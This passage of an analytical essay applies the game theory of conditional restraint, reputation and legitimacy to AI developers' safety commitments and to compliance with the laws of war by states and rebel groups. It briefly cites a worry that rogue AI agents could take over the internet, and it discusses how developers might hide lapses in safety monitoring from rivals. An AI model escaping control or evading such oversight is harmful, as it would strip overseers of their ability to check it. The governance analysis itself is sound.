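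The starting point matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. A ban on gas that began only once the enemy had proved its good faith would have protected few soldiers in 1940. Similarly, if Anthropic cannot tell whether a competitor has strong safeguards, the old rule gave it no grounds for lowering its own, so they stayed high, while the new rule gives it no grounds for raising them, so they stay where they are. Anthropic expects to be in this position often, writing that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies.

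Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry more about what comes next. A company that released a dangerous model in breach of a pause commitment would face scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but they do not expect the same reaction when a company publishes a report admitting high risk and then releases the model anyway. A pause would also have shown the world that a leading developer took the danger seriously. They also fear that competitors will treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

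Yet Williams and Freund end up mildly in favour of the change. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because a company planning to rely on its escape clause has a reason to play down the risk it is adding. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

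Their argument works well against keeping a promise that the company expected to break. It is a weaker defence of the new default, because Anthropic could have kept the high starting point and moved the escape clause from the footnote into the main text, with conditions like OpenAI's. Anthropic would still have been tempted to play down added risk, but it has the same temptation under the new policy, which lets it go ahead on the grounds that its rivals pose similar risks. Williams and Freund themselves think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

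Other developers can follow Anthropic's lead toward more restraint or less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. That looks like positive reciprocity, though governments and the public were also pressing every company to adopt such policies at the time.

### Whether developers can punish each other

Conditional restraint between armies depends on the threat of retaliation. That threat can work among AI developers only if a violation hurts the rival, the rival finds out about it, and the rival can respond in kind without making things worse for itself.

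A developer that skips safeguards hurts its rivals commercially, because it releases sooner and may take their customers, investors and staff. But the dangers that the safeguards were meant to prevent, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, would mainly harm the public. When an army shoots prisoners, by contrast, the victims belong to the other side, whose government has a direct reason to respond.

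Answering a rival's breach in kind is the hardest condition to meet. A developer can respond to a careless rival by dropping its own safeguards, which recovers some of its competitive position but adds to the danger. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 addresses a similar difficulty. It lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party, but not the rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Suspending those rules would punish people who had no part in the breach, and so would dropping AI safeguards.

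For the two armies, the threat was enough to maintain restraint if d was at least (T − R)/(T − P), which came to 0.5 with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. A developer may have far more to gain from a violation, since a lead could give it AI that speeds up its own research. With T = 20 and the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. If the rival needs four rounds to notice the violation, d⁴ must reach that threshold, so d must be at least 0.97.

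If d is the chance that the contest goes on for another round, a d of 0.89 means an expected length of about nine and a half rounds, and 0.97 means about 36. With monthly rounds, the developers would have to expect a contest of nearly ten months if they saw violations at once, and of about three years if they saw them four months late. The value of 20 is only an illustration, but these periods are uncomfortably long. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. A developer that expected the contest to be settled in a year would have a d of about 0.92, which is high enough if it expects its rivals to notice cheating immediately, but not if it expects them to take four months.

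If the danger makes mutual violation terrible for everyone, the threshold falls, but the threat to break the rule in return becomes hard to believe. Suppose P is −10. The threshold falls to 17/30, or 0.57. But a developer whose rival has broken the rule gets 0 by holding back alone and −10 by joining in, so it would rather hold back, and the rival knows it. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

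While the developers most afraid of AI make the least convincing threats, those that see little danger in a race are the hardest to deter. Such a developer might put P at 2, only slightly worse than mutual restraint, which raises the threshold to 0.94.

The model also assumes a later round in which rivals can retaliate. If the first company to automate its research gained a permanent lead, its rivals could not punish it for the violation.

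### What rivals can see

Competitors can test a model within hours of its release, but they cannot see how a company trains a model, how it uses the model internally before release, or how well it guards the weights. Violations in these areas are the ones that take four months to notice in the last calculation, if anyone notices them at all.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it may cut material from the public version to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. It must disclose that it has made cuts, yet a competitor that reads only the public version could still overestimate Anthropic's safeguards. This error harms reciprocity less than a false alarm would, because it does not set off retaliation. But when public reports can leave material out, a developer can let its monitoring slip without its competitors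 finding out, and competitors who understand this will discount good reports from everyone.

Anthropic's rules require outside review in only a few cases. An external reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The company's leaders, the board or the trust decide whether a report qualifies, and the trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and need the trust's approval. They see the report with almost nothing removed and may publish their criticisms, except for confidential details. At least 200 employees also get the unredacted report, so somebody inside could object if the public version were misleading.

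Amodei went further in September 2026 and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. This resembles inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention more than a published report, because the evaluators do not depend on what the company chooses to write down. But they are there at the company's invitation, whereas a state party to the convention cannot simply turn inspectors away.

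Hardware might provide a check that requires less trust. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that specialised AI chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips, and the developer would have to show that its declared training run could have produced those snapshots. Since frontier training needs thousands of these chips, inspectors could catch a large secret run by checking fairly few. This would turn a limit on the size of training runs into a bright line like "no gas". Inspectors would still learn little about whether a company's filters work or whether its staff can misuse a model.

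### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Employees made the case for a joint slowdown before their chief executives did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow all frontier AI development at once.

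On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. An Anthropic researcher had resigned a few days earlier with a public warning about the dangers of AI. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's call, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier.

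Their offers differed in what they made conditional.

| Chief executive | Offered without waiting for others | Left to depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, agreed with other developers and democratic governments; agreements with China |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | The same access, following Anthropic; safety cases before major training runs | Consistent federal safety requirements, which he welcomed but did not want to wait for |
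| Elon Musk (xAI) | Nothing specific in his first response | Nothing specific in his first response |

Altman's promise on evaluators, which he made within a day of Amodei's, is the clearest case of one developer matching another's restraint. This kind of restraint is also the easiest to match. Admitting evaluators takes some staff time and gives up some secrecy, but it does not by itself delay a model, and outsiders can see whether the evaluators are there. Nobody matched a delay in those days, because nobody had offered a definite one. "Pace the frontier" is also a poor bright line, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company that releases a model in November instead of October slowed down or was simply late.

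The two companies may also have acted alike because they faced the same public alarm, just as two armies may behave alike because they are fighting the same war. Critics suspected commercial motives, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic.

Armies can negotiate a ceasefire without breaking the law, but competing companies that agree to slow down may violate antitrust rules, which forbid rivals to restrict output together. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would permit safety talks between rivals without requiring the government to take part. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that he had also told his staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and that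 he hoped rivals would follow. Companies cannot request such a waiver in the European Union, which abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

The largest condition is China's participation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the levels of agreement that Amodei thought possible between the United States and its adversaries. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast models can improve themselves. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent, and argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice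 little strategic advantage.

If that is true, it weakens the case for making a modest slowdown conditional, because a developer that loses little by slowing slightly can do so alone. Anthropic's collective-action argument then applies mainly to long pauses. The missile comparison is also imperfect, because the Americans and Soviets could count silos by satellite, but developers cannot count training runs that way.

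In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. He proposed that Congress write embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improving AI into law. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help with noise, because a government that can quickly explain an accident is less likely to have it mistaken for policy. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. However, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

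Amodei says companies can also raise each other's standards by example, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead this race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are badly inadequate. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes does not.

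*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 7 December Amodei had stated his condition more exactly: he would support a pause only as part of a global freeze that included China and that others could verify. Such a freeze would need inspectors, or chip records of the kind Shavit describes, in American and Chinese data centres.

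## Reputation with outside audiences

Ethiopia had no poison gas to retaliate with when Italy invaded in 1935, so reciprocity could not protect its people. Any restraint on Italy had to come from people outside the fighting, whether other governments, their voters or the Italian public. Reputation restrains a belligerent that fears its conduct will lead outsiders to expect worse of it and treat it accordingly.

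Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, define a state's reputation as what others currently believe about how reliably it keeps its commitments. If a government shells a hospital and an ally calls off a planned treaty because it now doubts the government's word, the government has lost reputation. An enemy shelling a hospital in return would be an example of reciprocity. Legitimacy concerns a status that an audience can grant or refuse, such as recognition as a state.

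Sanctions are harder to classify. A country that stops trading with the government over the hospital may still expect it to honour trade contracts, and only want to force it to change. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty. A state imposing one pulls back where it will hurt the violator most, while a state that doubts a partner's reliability pulls back where another breach would hurt itself most. Many penalties for war crimes look like linkage penalties. A belligerent may fear both responses, and most studies of war cannot separate them.

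### What an audience has to do

An audience can deter a violation only if it would learn of the violation, blame the actor for it, care about it and be able to punish the actor. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the violator would be punished in only 24% of cases (0.7⁴). To deter anyone, the punishment would then have to outweigh the gain from the violation by more than four to one.

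Violations are hard to detect because armies hide their crimes. Downs and Jones add that information about compliance with many agreements is extremely poor and often comes from the states themselves.

Those who break rules may not be blamed, because they have many possible excuses. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that most treaty violations result from unclear wording, a lack of capacity to comply or unexpected changes in circumstances, rather than calculated cheating. A government can call a massacre the crime of a few undisciplined soldiers. An audience that believes this may think less of the army without trusting the government's promises any less.

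An audience that knows whom to blame may still see no reason to change how it deals with the violator. Downs and Jones argue that states have separate reputations in separate fields. A breach should lower expectations only for agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. Suppose an alliance is worth 10 to a state and a fishing treaty is worth 3, and a crisis reduces the value of keeping each by 5. The state will break the fishing treaty and keep the alliance, so its allies learn little from the breach. If it had broken the alliance, its fishing partners would have had good reason to worry.

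This explains why the United States could be behind on its United Nations dues without alarming NATO, whose bills it was paying. It also means that reputation protects powerful partners best, because breaking a promise to a weak state is little evidence that a government will break its promises to a strong one. Downs and Jones expect reputation to matter least in human rights and environmental agreements. For example, if a government shoots prisoners because it cannot spare guards, its creditors learn little about whether it will repay them.

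Their argument covers only reputation for reliability, and they accept that a violator's social standing may suffer more. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, proposes a different cost for matters of security, where losing access to future treaties is a weak threat. It argues that other states take a violation of international law as a shared sign that the violator is dangerous. Being seen as dangerous would matter more to a government at war than being seen as unreliable, though it is most effective as a deterrent against governments that others already have reason to fear.

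Finally, an audience may be unable or unwilling to punish the violator. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but it did not threaten to keep China out of arms or environmental agreements, and most states made no threats. A leader close to defeat may also not expect to survive long enough to face any audience.

### Democracies and their own voters

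An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces from an audience for breaking a public promise. Voters can remove a leader more easily than the subjects of an autocracy can, so democratic leaders should be more careful to keep their public promises, including those they make by ratifying treaties.

Morrow's data on the laws of war partly fit this. In the draft chapters circulated by the IILJ, democracies that had ratified the relevant treaty complied more than those that had not, which had the worst record of any group. This difference was the third-largest effect in the model, after the issue at stake and reciprocity under joint ratification. For other states, ratifying alone made little difference.

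Some of the gap comes from aerial bombing. There was no treaty on bombing to ratify, so every democracy counts as not having ratified one, and democracies, above all the United States, carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns. When Morrow left bombing out, the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified fell by about a third.

Morrow considers three explanations for democracies' restraint in war. The first, that they carry their peaceful domestic habits into war, fails because their good behavior depended on whether they had ratified. The second, the audience-cost explanation, is that ratification tells voters which promises to hold their leaders to. The third is that officials in democracies obey ratified treaties because their governments are bound by law. The last two both predict that ratification leads to restraint, and Morrow's evidence cannot distinguish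 them. Evidence on secret violations could help, because a leader who feared only voters would feel free to commit them, while a law-bound government would not. However, the data do not record which violations governments expected to keep secret.

A third possibility is screening, since the democracies that ratified may have been the ones that meant to comply. The record on reservations is consistent with this. Democracies that attached a reservation to a treaty complied no worse than others, perhaps because they had read the text carefully and objected only to the rules they could not keep.

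Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that joining the treaties reduced civilian deaths, even for democracies. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies to kill over 50,000 noncombatants in a war, and that they killed more when a war became one of attrition. One explanation is that voters punish leaders for losing and for the deaths of their own soldiers, so a leader who bombs cities to shorten a war may be responding to the same voters who are supposed to restrain him.

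Public opinion experiments give some support to this darker reading. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. More than half preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. In Chilton's survey experiment, the qualified support for restraint also depended on an expectation that the enemy would reciprocate. If voters stop demanding restraint once the enemy breaks the rules, audience costs do little to preserve restraint when reciprocity fails.

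### Foreign governments and foreign voters

Foreign audiences have less reason than voters at home to excuse a violation, because the soldiers it might save are not theirs. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2014), an earlier study by Prorok and Appel of the same wars, argues that an outside state will press a belligerent to spare civilians only if it has both the will and the opportunity. Prorok and Appel assumed that democracies have the will, because they value the rule of law, and that strong allies, trading partners and fellow members of international organisations have the opportunity, because they have something to withhold. Belligerents that had ratified the treaties protecting civilians complied more when they had relatively strong democratic partners of these kinds.

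This is evidence for outside pressure, but Prorok and Appel describe coercion, which is closer to a linkage penalty than to lost trust. The evidence also has the same screening problem as their later study.

The theory assumes that the public in a powerful democracy cares how foreigners fight. Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, tested this with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, France and the United Kingdom. Everyone read about a civil war in an unnamed country. Some, chosen at random, read that the government had been "following" the international laws that limit how combatants may fight, and others read that it had been "violating" them. The opposition group's conduct varied separately in the same way. The table gives average approval of how each side fought, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

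| Country surveyed | Government violates | Government complies | Opposition violates | Opposition complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| United Kingdom | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Respondents judged each side's conduct independently of the other's, so they did not excuse a violation when the enemy had committed one too. This differs from Chilton's result, perhaps because these respondents were judging someone else's war. They approved of compliance partly because they thought it improved a side's reputation in the world and partly because they thought it morally right.

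Higher approval did not lead to much willingness to act. Compliance raised American support for military intervention on the opposition's behalf from about 8.5% to 16%, and British support for intervening on the government's side from about 12% to 16%. Support for economic aid rose more widely, though only modestly. In a smaller American survey in March 2024, Lupu and Wallace also described the American interests at stake. Compliance raised approval of the government by about 54% when those interests were high and 25% when they were low, which suggests that people care about the law even when other interests are at stake.

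The design assumes the first two steps of the argument. Respondents learned of the violation from a neutral source, with no denials or competing accounts, and knew who was responsible. Newspaper readers during a real war rarely have either advantage.

### Public shaming

Campaigners publicise abuses and name the people responsible, to try to supply the information that the experiment took for granted. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied criticism of governments by human rights groups, the news media and United Nations bodies, across 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After such criticism, governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killing and torture, which sometimes increased. Some governments may have made political reforms because these were easier than reducing the violence.

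Matthew Krain, also a political scientist, reached a more hopeful result when he studied genocides and mass killings of political opponents between 1976 and 2008. The killing tended to become less severe after human rights groups, the Western media or international organisations shamed the perpetrators. His result differs from the earlier one partly because he asked whether massacres already under way became smaller, and a massacre that has attracted the world's attention may be near its peak. Critics also choose their targets, so comparing governments they shamed with governments they ignored can mislead in either direction.

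### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court can issue warrants but has no police to carry them out. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, argue that it deters both through the fear of trial, which they call prosecutorial deterrence, and through the reactions of others, which they call social deterrence. For example, donors may withdraw aid, or citizens may turn against a leader whom the Court accuses.

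A study of 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and of 264 rebel groups, counted the civilians that each government or group intentionally killed each year between 1989 and 2011. After allowing for the type of government, any current civil war and killings by rebels, it estimated that a government that had joined the International Criminal Court killed about 53 civilians for every 100 killed by a similar non-member. It also estimated that each additional action by the prosecutor per year, such as an investigation or a warrant, averaged over three years, cut government killings by about 43%. Stronger domestic laws against the same crimes cut them by an estimated 39% for each point on a four-point scale.

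In member states, each additional human rights organisation was associated with roughly three to six fewer killings by the government, while in non-member states there was almost no association. Foreign aid showed a similar pattern. Outside audiences seem to need both a clear rule to point to and something to withhold in order to restrain a government.

An article on the website OpenGlobalRights criticised an earlier version of the study, arguing that the result could reflect which governments chose to join the Court. Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria all committed large-scale atrocities in the period, and none had joined. A government may also join to use the Court against its rebels, as Uganda's did. Jo and Simmons matched members with similar non-members, and the results held. But they accept that unmeasured differences remain, such as whether a ruler privately expects to need a massacre.

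The estimate for the prosecutor's actions has a separate weakness. It relies on a number that is the same for every country in a given year, so anything else that changed worldwide at the same time could produce the same pattern. Failures in Libya and Sudan are weak evidence against the estimate for membership, because neither country was a member.

In the original study, a state's joining the Court had no clear effect on killings by rebels, but each additional action by the prosecutor seemed to cut them by about 17%. In 2017 Jo and Simmons corrected an error that had duplicated some of the rebel data. After the correction, the effect of these actions was only marginally significant, and state membership appeared to be associated with more killing by rebels, the opposite of what their theory predicts. The results for governments did not change.

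### Sudan and the limits of condemnation

Government forces and allied militias began destroying villages on a large scale in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003. In September 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, called it genocide. The United Nations Security Council referred Darfur to the Court in 2005, and in 2009 the Court issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir. Sudan responded by expelling thirteen foreign aid organisations. The killing had passed its peak by then, but government forces were still burning villages in 2014, and Bashir stayed in power until the army removed him in 2019.

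The world knew about the crimes, blamed the government and seemed to care, but it did not impose serious consequences. The United States had little left to withdraw because it had imposed a trade embargo in 1997. China, the largest buyer of Sudan's oil, did not want to apply pressure and could veto strong measures in the Security Council. In 2015 Bashir visited South Africa, a member of the Court, and flew home even though a South African court had ordered the government to keep him there. His government believed it was fighting for its survival, and it answered its critics with what the OpenGlobalRights article calls toothless measures, such as investigations that produced no results.

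An audience at home can reward a leader for defying outsiders, as happened in Kenya. In late 2011 nearly 60% of Kenyans supported the International Criminal Court's case against politicians accused over the violence after the 2007 election. One of the accused, Uhuru Kenyatta, campaigned against the Court, calling it imperialist, and won the presidency in 2013. The case against him collapsed after the bribery and murder of witnesses.

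### Which actors have something to lose

Outside audiences have the most influence over governments that depend on aid or on democratic allies, have publicly accepted a specific rule, and tolerate local groups able to report on them. New governments may also be easier to influence because, as Downs and Jones point out, they have no separate records yet, so partners judge them on whatever they do first.

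A government has much less reason to care what outsiders think if it already has a terrible reputation, a rich patron or a war it cannot risk losing. Powerful states are also hard to punish. Their weaker partners have the most reason to take a breach as a warning, but they are the least able to respond.

Foreign governments can't punish most rebel groups by closing their embassies or cutting their aid, because most have neither. In the corrected data from Jo and Simmons, the most consistent predictors of how many civilians a group kills are its strength relative to the government and the government's own conduct. Outside opinion is most likely to matter to groups that want recognition from abroad, because outsiders can withhold it.

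## Legitimacy seeking by armed groups

Some rebel groups want legitimacy, which only others can give them. A separatist movement may want foreign governments to recognise a new state, and a guerrilla army may want the people of a region to accept it as their government. This desire could explain why some rebels show restraint when the other mechanisms give them little reason to.

### Why rebels are a hard test

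Rebels did not write the laws of war and cannot join the treaties, and they often have much to gain by breaking them. A group short of fighters can recruit children, and a group that fears informers can kill the villagers it suspects. In her 2015 book *Compliant Rebels*, Jo calls rebel compliance a "hard test" of international law for these reasons.

States have deliberately limited armed groups' role in negotiating and joining treaties on the laws of war, because they do not want to give legitimacy to their challengers. The states that negotiated the Additional Protocols of 1977 let a few movements, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization, attend and speak but not vote (Fazal 2017, *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War*). Switzerland, which keeps the Geneva Conventions on behalf of their members, did not accept a Palestinian request to join because Palestine was not then a recognised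 state (Konaev and Fazal 2018, *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*).

Reciprocity gives rebels little reason to keep the rules either. Captured rebels have no right to prisoner-of-war status in a civil war, so a government may prosecute them for taking up arms even if they kept every rule. Governments also often attack civilians first. Fazal found that rebels were three times more likely to target civilians if the government had targeted civilians on their side. Reciprocity in civil wars therefore seems to spread violations more often than restraint.

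### How the wish for acceptance could restrain a group

Legitimacy seeking can explain why an armed group keeps a rule if four conditions hold. The group must want a status, such as statehood or a share in government. Some audience must be able to grant that status, care about the rule, and be able to see whether the group keeps it. A gang that only wants to sell diamonds fails the first condition, and a group that lets nobody visit its prisons fails the last.

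Even a group that meets all four conditions has to weigh the chance of recognition against the military advantage it gives up. Suppose recognition is worth B to the group, restraint raises its chance of recognition by p, and breaking the rule would bring a military advantage worth M. Restraint is the better choice if pB is greater than M. If B = 100 and p = 0.05, then pB is 5, so the group would give up a weapon worth 3 to it but keep one worth 8.

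This account predicts that groups that need recognition most will hold back more, because B is large, and that strong groups will find restraint easier, because they have other ways to fight and M is small. If nothing a group does can change whether it gets recognition, p is zero and this reason for restraint disappears, however much the group wants recognition.

### How many groups hold back

The most detailed count comes from Stanton's 2016 book *Violence and Restraint in Civil War*, which covers all civil wars between 1989 and 2010. Stanton recorded whether each side used any of four severe forms of violence against civilians, rather than counting deaths.

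| Form of violence | Rebel groups that used it | Governments that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Massacring civilians face to face | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Burning homes and crops | 27.2% | 47.1% |
| Bombing or shelling civilian targets | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| Expelling civilians from territory for good | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| None of the four | 41.8% | 49% |

The rebel column covers 103 groups. If each form of violence had been independent of the others, only about 32% of rebel groups and 27% of governments would have avoided all four. The actual shares are higher because a side that used one form was more likely to use another. This suggests that restraint is a trait of the group as a whole, not just a result of which weapons it had.

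A group in the last row of the table may still have killed civilians. Stanton writes that every civil war involves some violence against them, and a group that shot suspected informers one at a time could count as restrained.

Other measures give very different shares. Duck of Minerva reports that 61% of organised armed actors, including states, did not deliberately target civilians between 2002 and 2007. A group has less time to commit an atrocity in six years than in twenty-two, and a measure based on deaths misses burned villages. Jo writes that about 60 of some 300 rebel groups were still using child soldiers, so perhaps 80% were not, or their use had not been detected.

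The share of groups that let the International Committee of the Red Cross visit detainees is much lower. Jo writes that 30% of rebel groups had allowed this at some point, but the count in her footnote is 47 of 251 groups, or 19%. Some of the others may have held no prisoners. Still, a group has to let visitors in to be counted as allowing access, whereas it can appear restrained on child soldiers because nobody has investigated it.

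### Which groups hold back

Jo studied whether rebel groups active between 1989 and 2009 killed civilians, used child soldiers and gave access to detainees. She argues that groups which seek legitimacy comply more than groups indifferent to it. She counts a group as seeking legitimacy if it has a political programme, deep ties to a local population, or foreign sponsors who care about human rights.

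Her example is the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), which fought the government of El Salvador from 1981 to 1991. In 1988 it published a document arguing that its methods were consistent with humanitarian norms, and in 1990 it signed a human rights agreement with the government. It kidnapped and killed government sympathisers, but a United Nations commission found that the army had committed the vast majority of the abuses. The FMLN later became a lasting political party. The Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, by contrast, massacred about 6,000 people in the capital, Freetown, in January 1999. It also ran in elections after the war and won 2% of the vote.

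Jo and Thomson tested the argument in *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, which examined access to detainees in civil wars from 1991 to 2006. Rebels were more likely to let the Red Cross visit detainees if they had a legal political wing, relied on support at home, controlled territory or received support from abroad. Governments were more likely to do so if they were democracies and relied on foreign aid.

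Stanton puts more weight on how broad a base of support each side needs. Rebels who govern territory through councils or courts have to answer to the people who live there, and rebels who want to represent a whole country need to please more people than those who speak for one ethnic group. She applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that new and unstable ones badly need support at home and abroad. Indonesia's army terrorised the province of Aceh under the dictator Suharto, but the civilian leaders who took over after his fall in 1998 tried to restrain the army.

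She also expects rebels to show more restraint when fighting dictatorships than when fighting democracies. Bombing a city can make voters press an elected government for concessions, but a dictator can ignore the public. Rebels fighting a dictator therefore turn to foreign governments, which are more likely to help a group that has not massacred civilians. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought an elected government in Turkey, announced at a press conference in June 1993 that it would hit tourist targets. Less than three weeks later, bombs in the resort of Antalya wounded 26 people.

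Fazal instead sorts rebels by what they are fighting for. She expects the most violence against civilians from groups that live off plunder and from "religionist" groups, which want to replace the system of states with a religious order. She expects less from rebels who want to take over the central government, and the least from secessionists, who want a state of their own. This is partly because most governments recognise states, not governments. Rebels who capture a capital therefore inherit the recognition their country already has, while secessionists start with none and need the support of major powers and of the states in their region.

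In Fazal's study, secessionists were 30% less likely than other rebels to target civilians, and they appear to be half as likely to use child soldiers. Jo's 2019 review of Fazal's book *Wars of Law* (2018) accepts the pattern and describes how Fazal supported it with an original dataset on civil wars and with historical cases. But Jo notes that, uncomfortably, secessionists were using the law for political ends its makers had not intended.

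The three accounts overlap, and their differences matter mainly for groups like the PKK. The PKK fought for a Kurdish homeland, so Fazal's theory predicts restraint, while Stanton's predicts the bombings the group carried out.

### Geneva Call's Deeds of Commitment

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, offers rebel groups Deeds of Commitment to sign in place of treaties. In each deed, an armed group promises to keep a particular humanitarian rule. The first banned anti-personnel landmines, which most states had agreed to ban by treaty in 1997. There are now five deeds, including ones on child soldiers, sexual violence and, since 2021, starvation.

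A group that signs the landmine Deed promises never to use, make, acquire, store or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and to destroy those it has (Geneva Call, 2023). The ban also covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off, even if the explosive device is there only to prevent tampering. The 1997 treaty exempts some of those mines, so in this respect the rebels accept a stricter rule than the states.

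An armed group gains no legal status by signing a Deed of Commitment. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains that a Deed is a unilateral declaration, which the Canton of Geneva keeps in its archives, and that signing does not legitimise the group. If it did, governments might object to groups signing.

Signatories also agree to let Geneva Call check on them. It relies on the groups' own reports, information from other organisations in the area and its own visits. A photograph in a progress report by Geneva Call (2007) shows its staff inspecting a signatory's military stockpile.

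By January 2019 Geneva Call had worked with more than 120 armed groups and unrecognised authorities, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one Deed. In 2025 it was active in the Sahel and thirteen countries elsewhere (Geneva Call, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Its work still reaches a small share of armed groups. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, counts more than 380 armed groups of humanitarian concern and estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest.

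Signatories seem to do much of what they promised. Konaev and Fazal describe very high compliance with the landmine Deed, with groups disclosing the number and type of their mines, destroying stockpiles and reporting possible violations. Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, also conclude that the Deed can improve compliance, though both worked for Geneva Call. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed 20,493 mines by 2019. It did so during a long ceasefire, when it had little use for them, but it could no longer use those mines when fighting resumed in 2020.

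The pattern of who signs fits the pB and M calculation. Konaev and Fazal found that strong secessionist groups were almost 60% more likely to sign the landmine Deed than weak ones. Both want recognition, but mines are cheap, and a weak group may have little else to hold off an army.

Governments can also block the last step, making compliance visible. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM), which fought Indonesia for independence, decided not to sign Geneva Call's pledge because the government would not allow inspection visits, and GAM feared that it could not disprove false accusations without them. Turkey has consistently refused Geneva Call access, so the PKK, which signed in 2006, could claim credit for a promise that nobody could properly check.

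### When violence wins an audience

Seeking legitimacy restrains an armed group only if the audience it courts values restraint. The Islamic State circulated videos of its executions, and in 2014 its magazine defended the enslavement of Yazidi women. It also sought legitimacy, running courts, collecting taxes and calling its leader a caliph, the rightful ruler of all Muslims. But it wanted acceptance from people who would admire its severity, and it despised the governments that cared about the Geneva Conventions.

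Groups with similar beliefs can disagree about what their audience wants. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, whose group in Iraq later grew into the Islamic State. He urged Zarqawi to stop showing the killing of hostages because ordinary Muslims would never find it acceptable. Zawahiri was making a political calculation, not applying humanitarian law, and his reasoning was much like what Jo and Stanton attribute to more restrained rebels.

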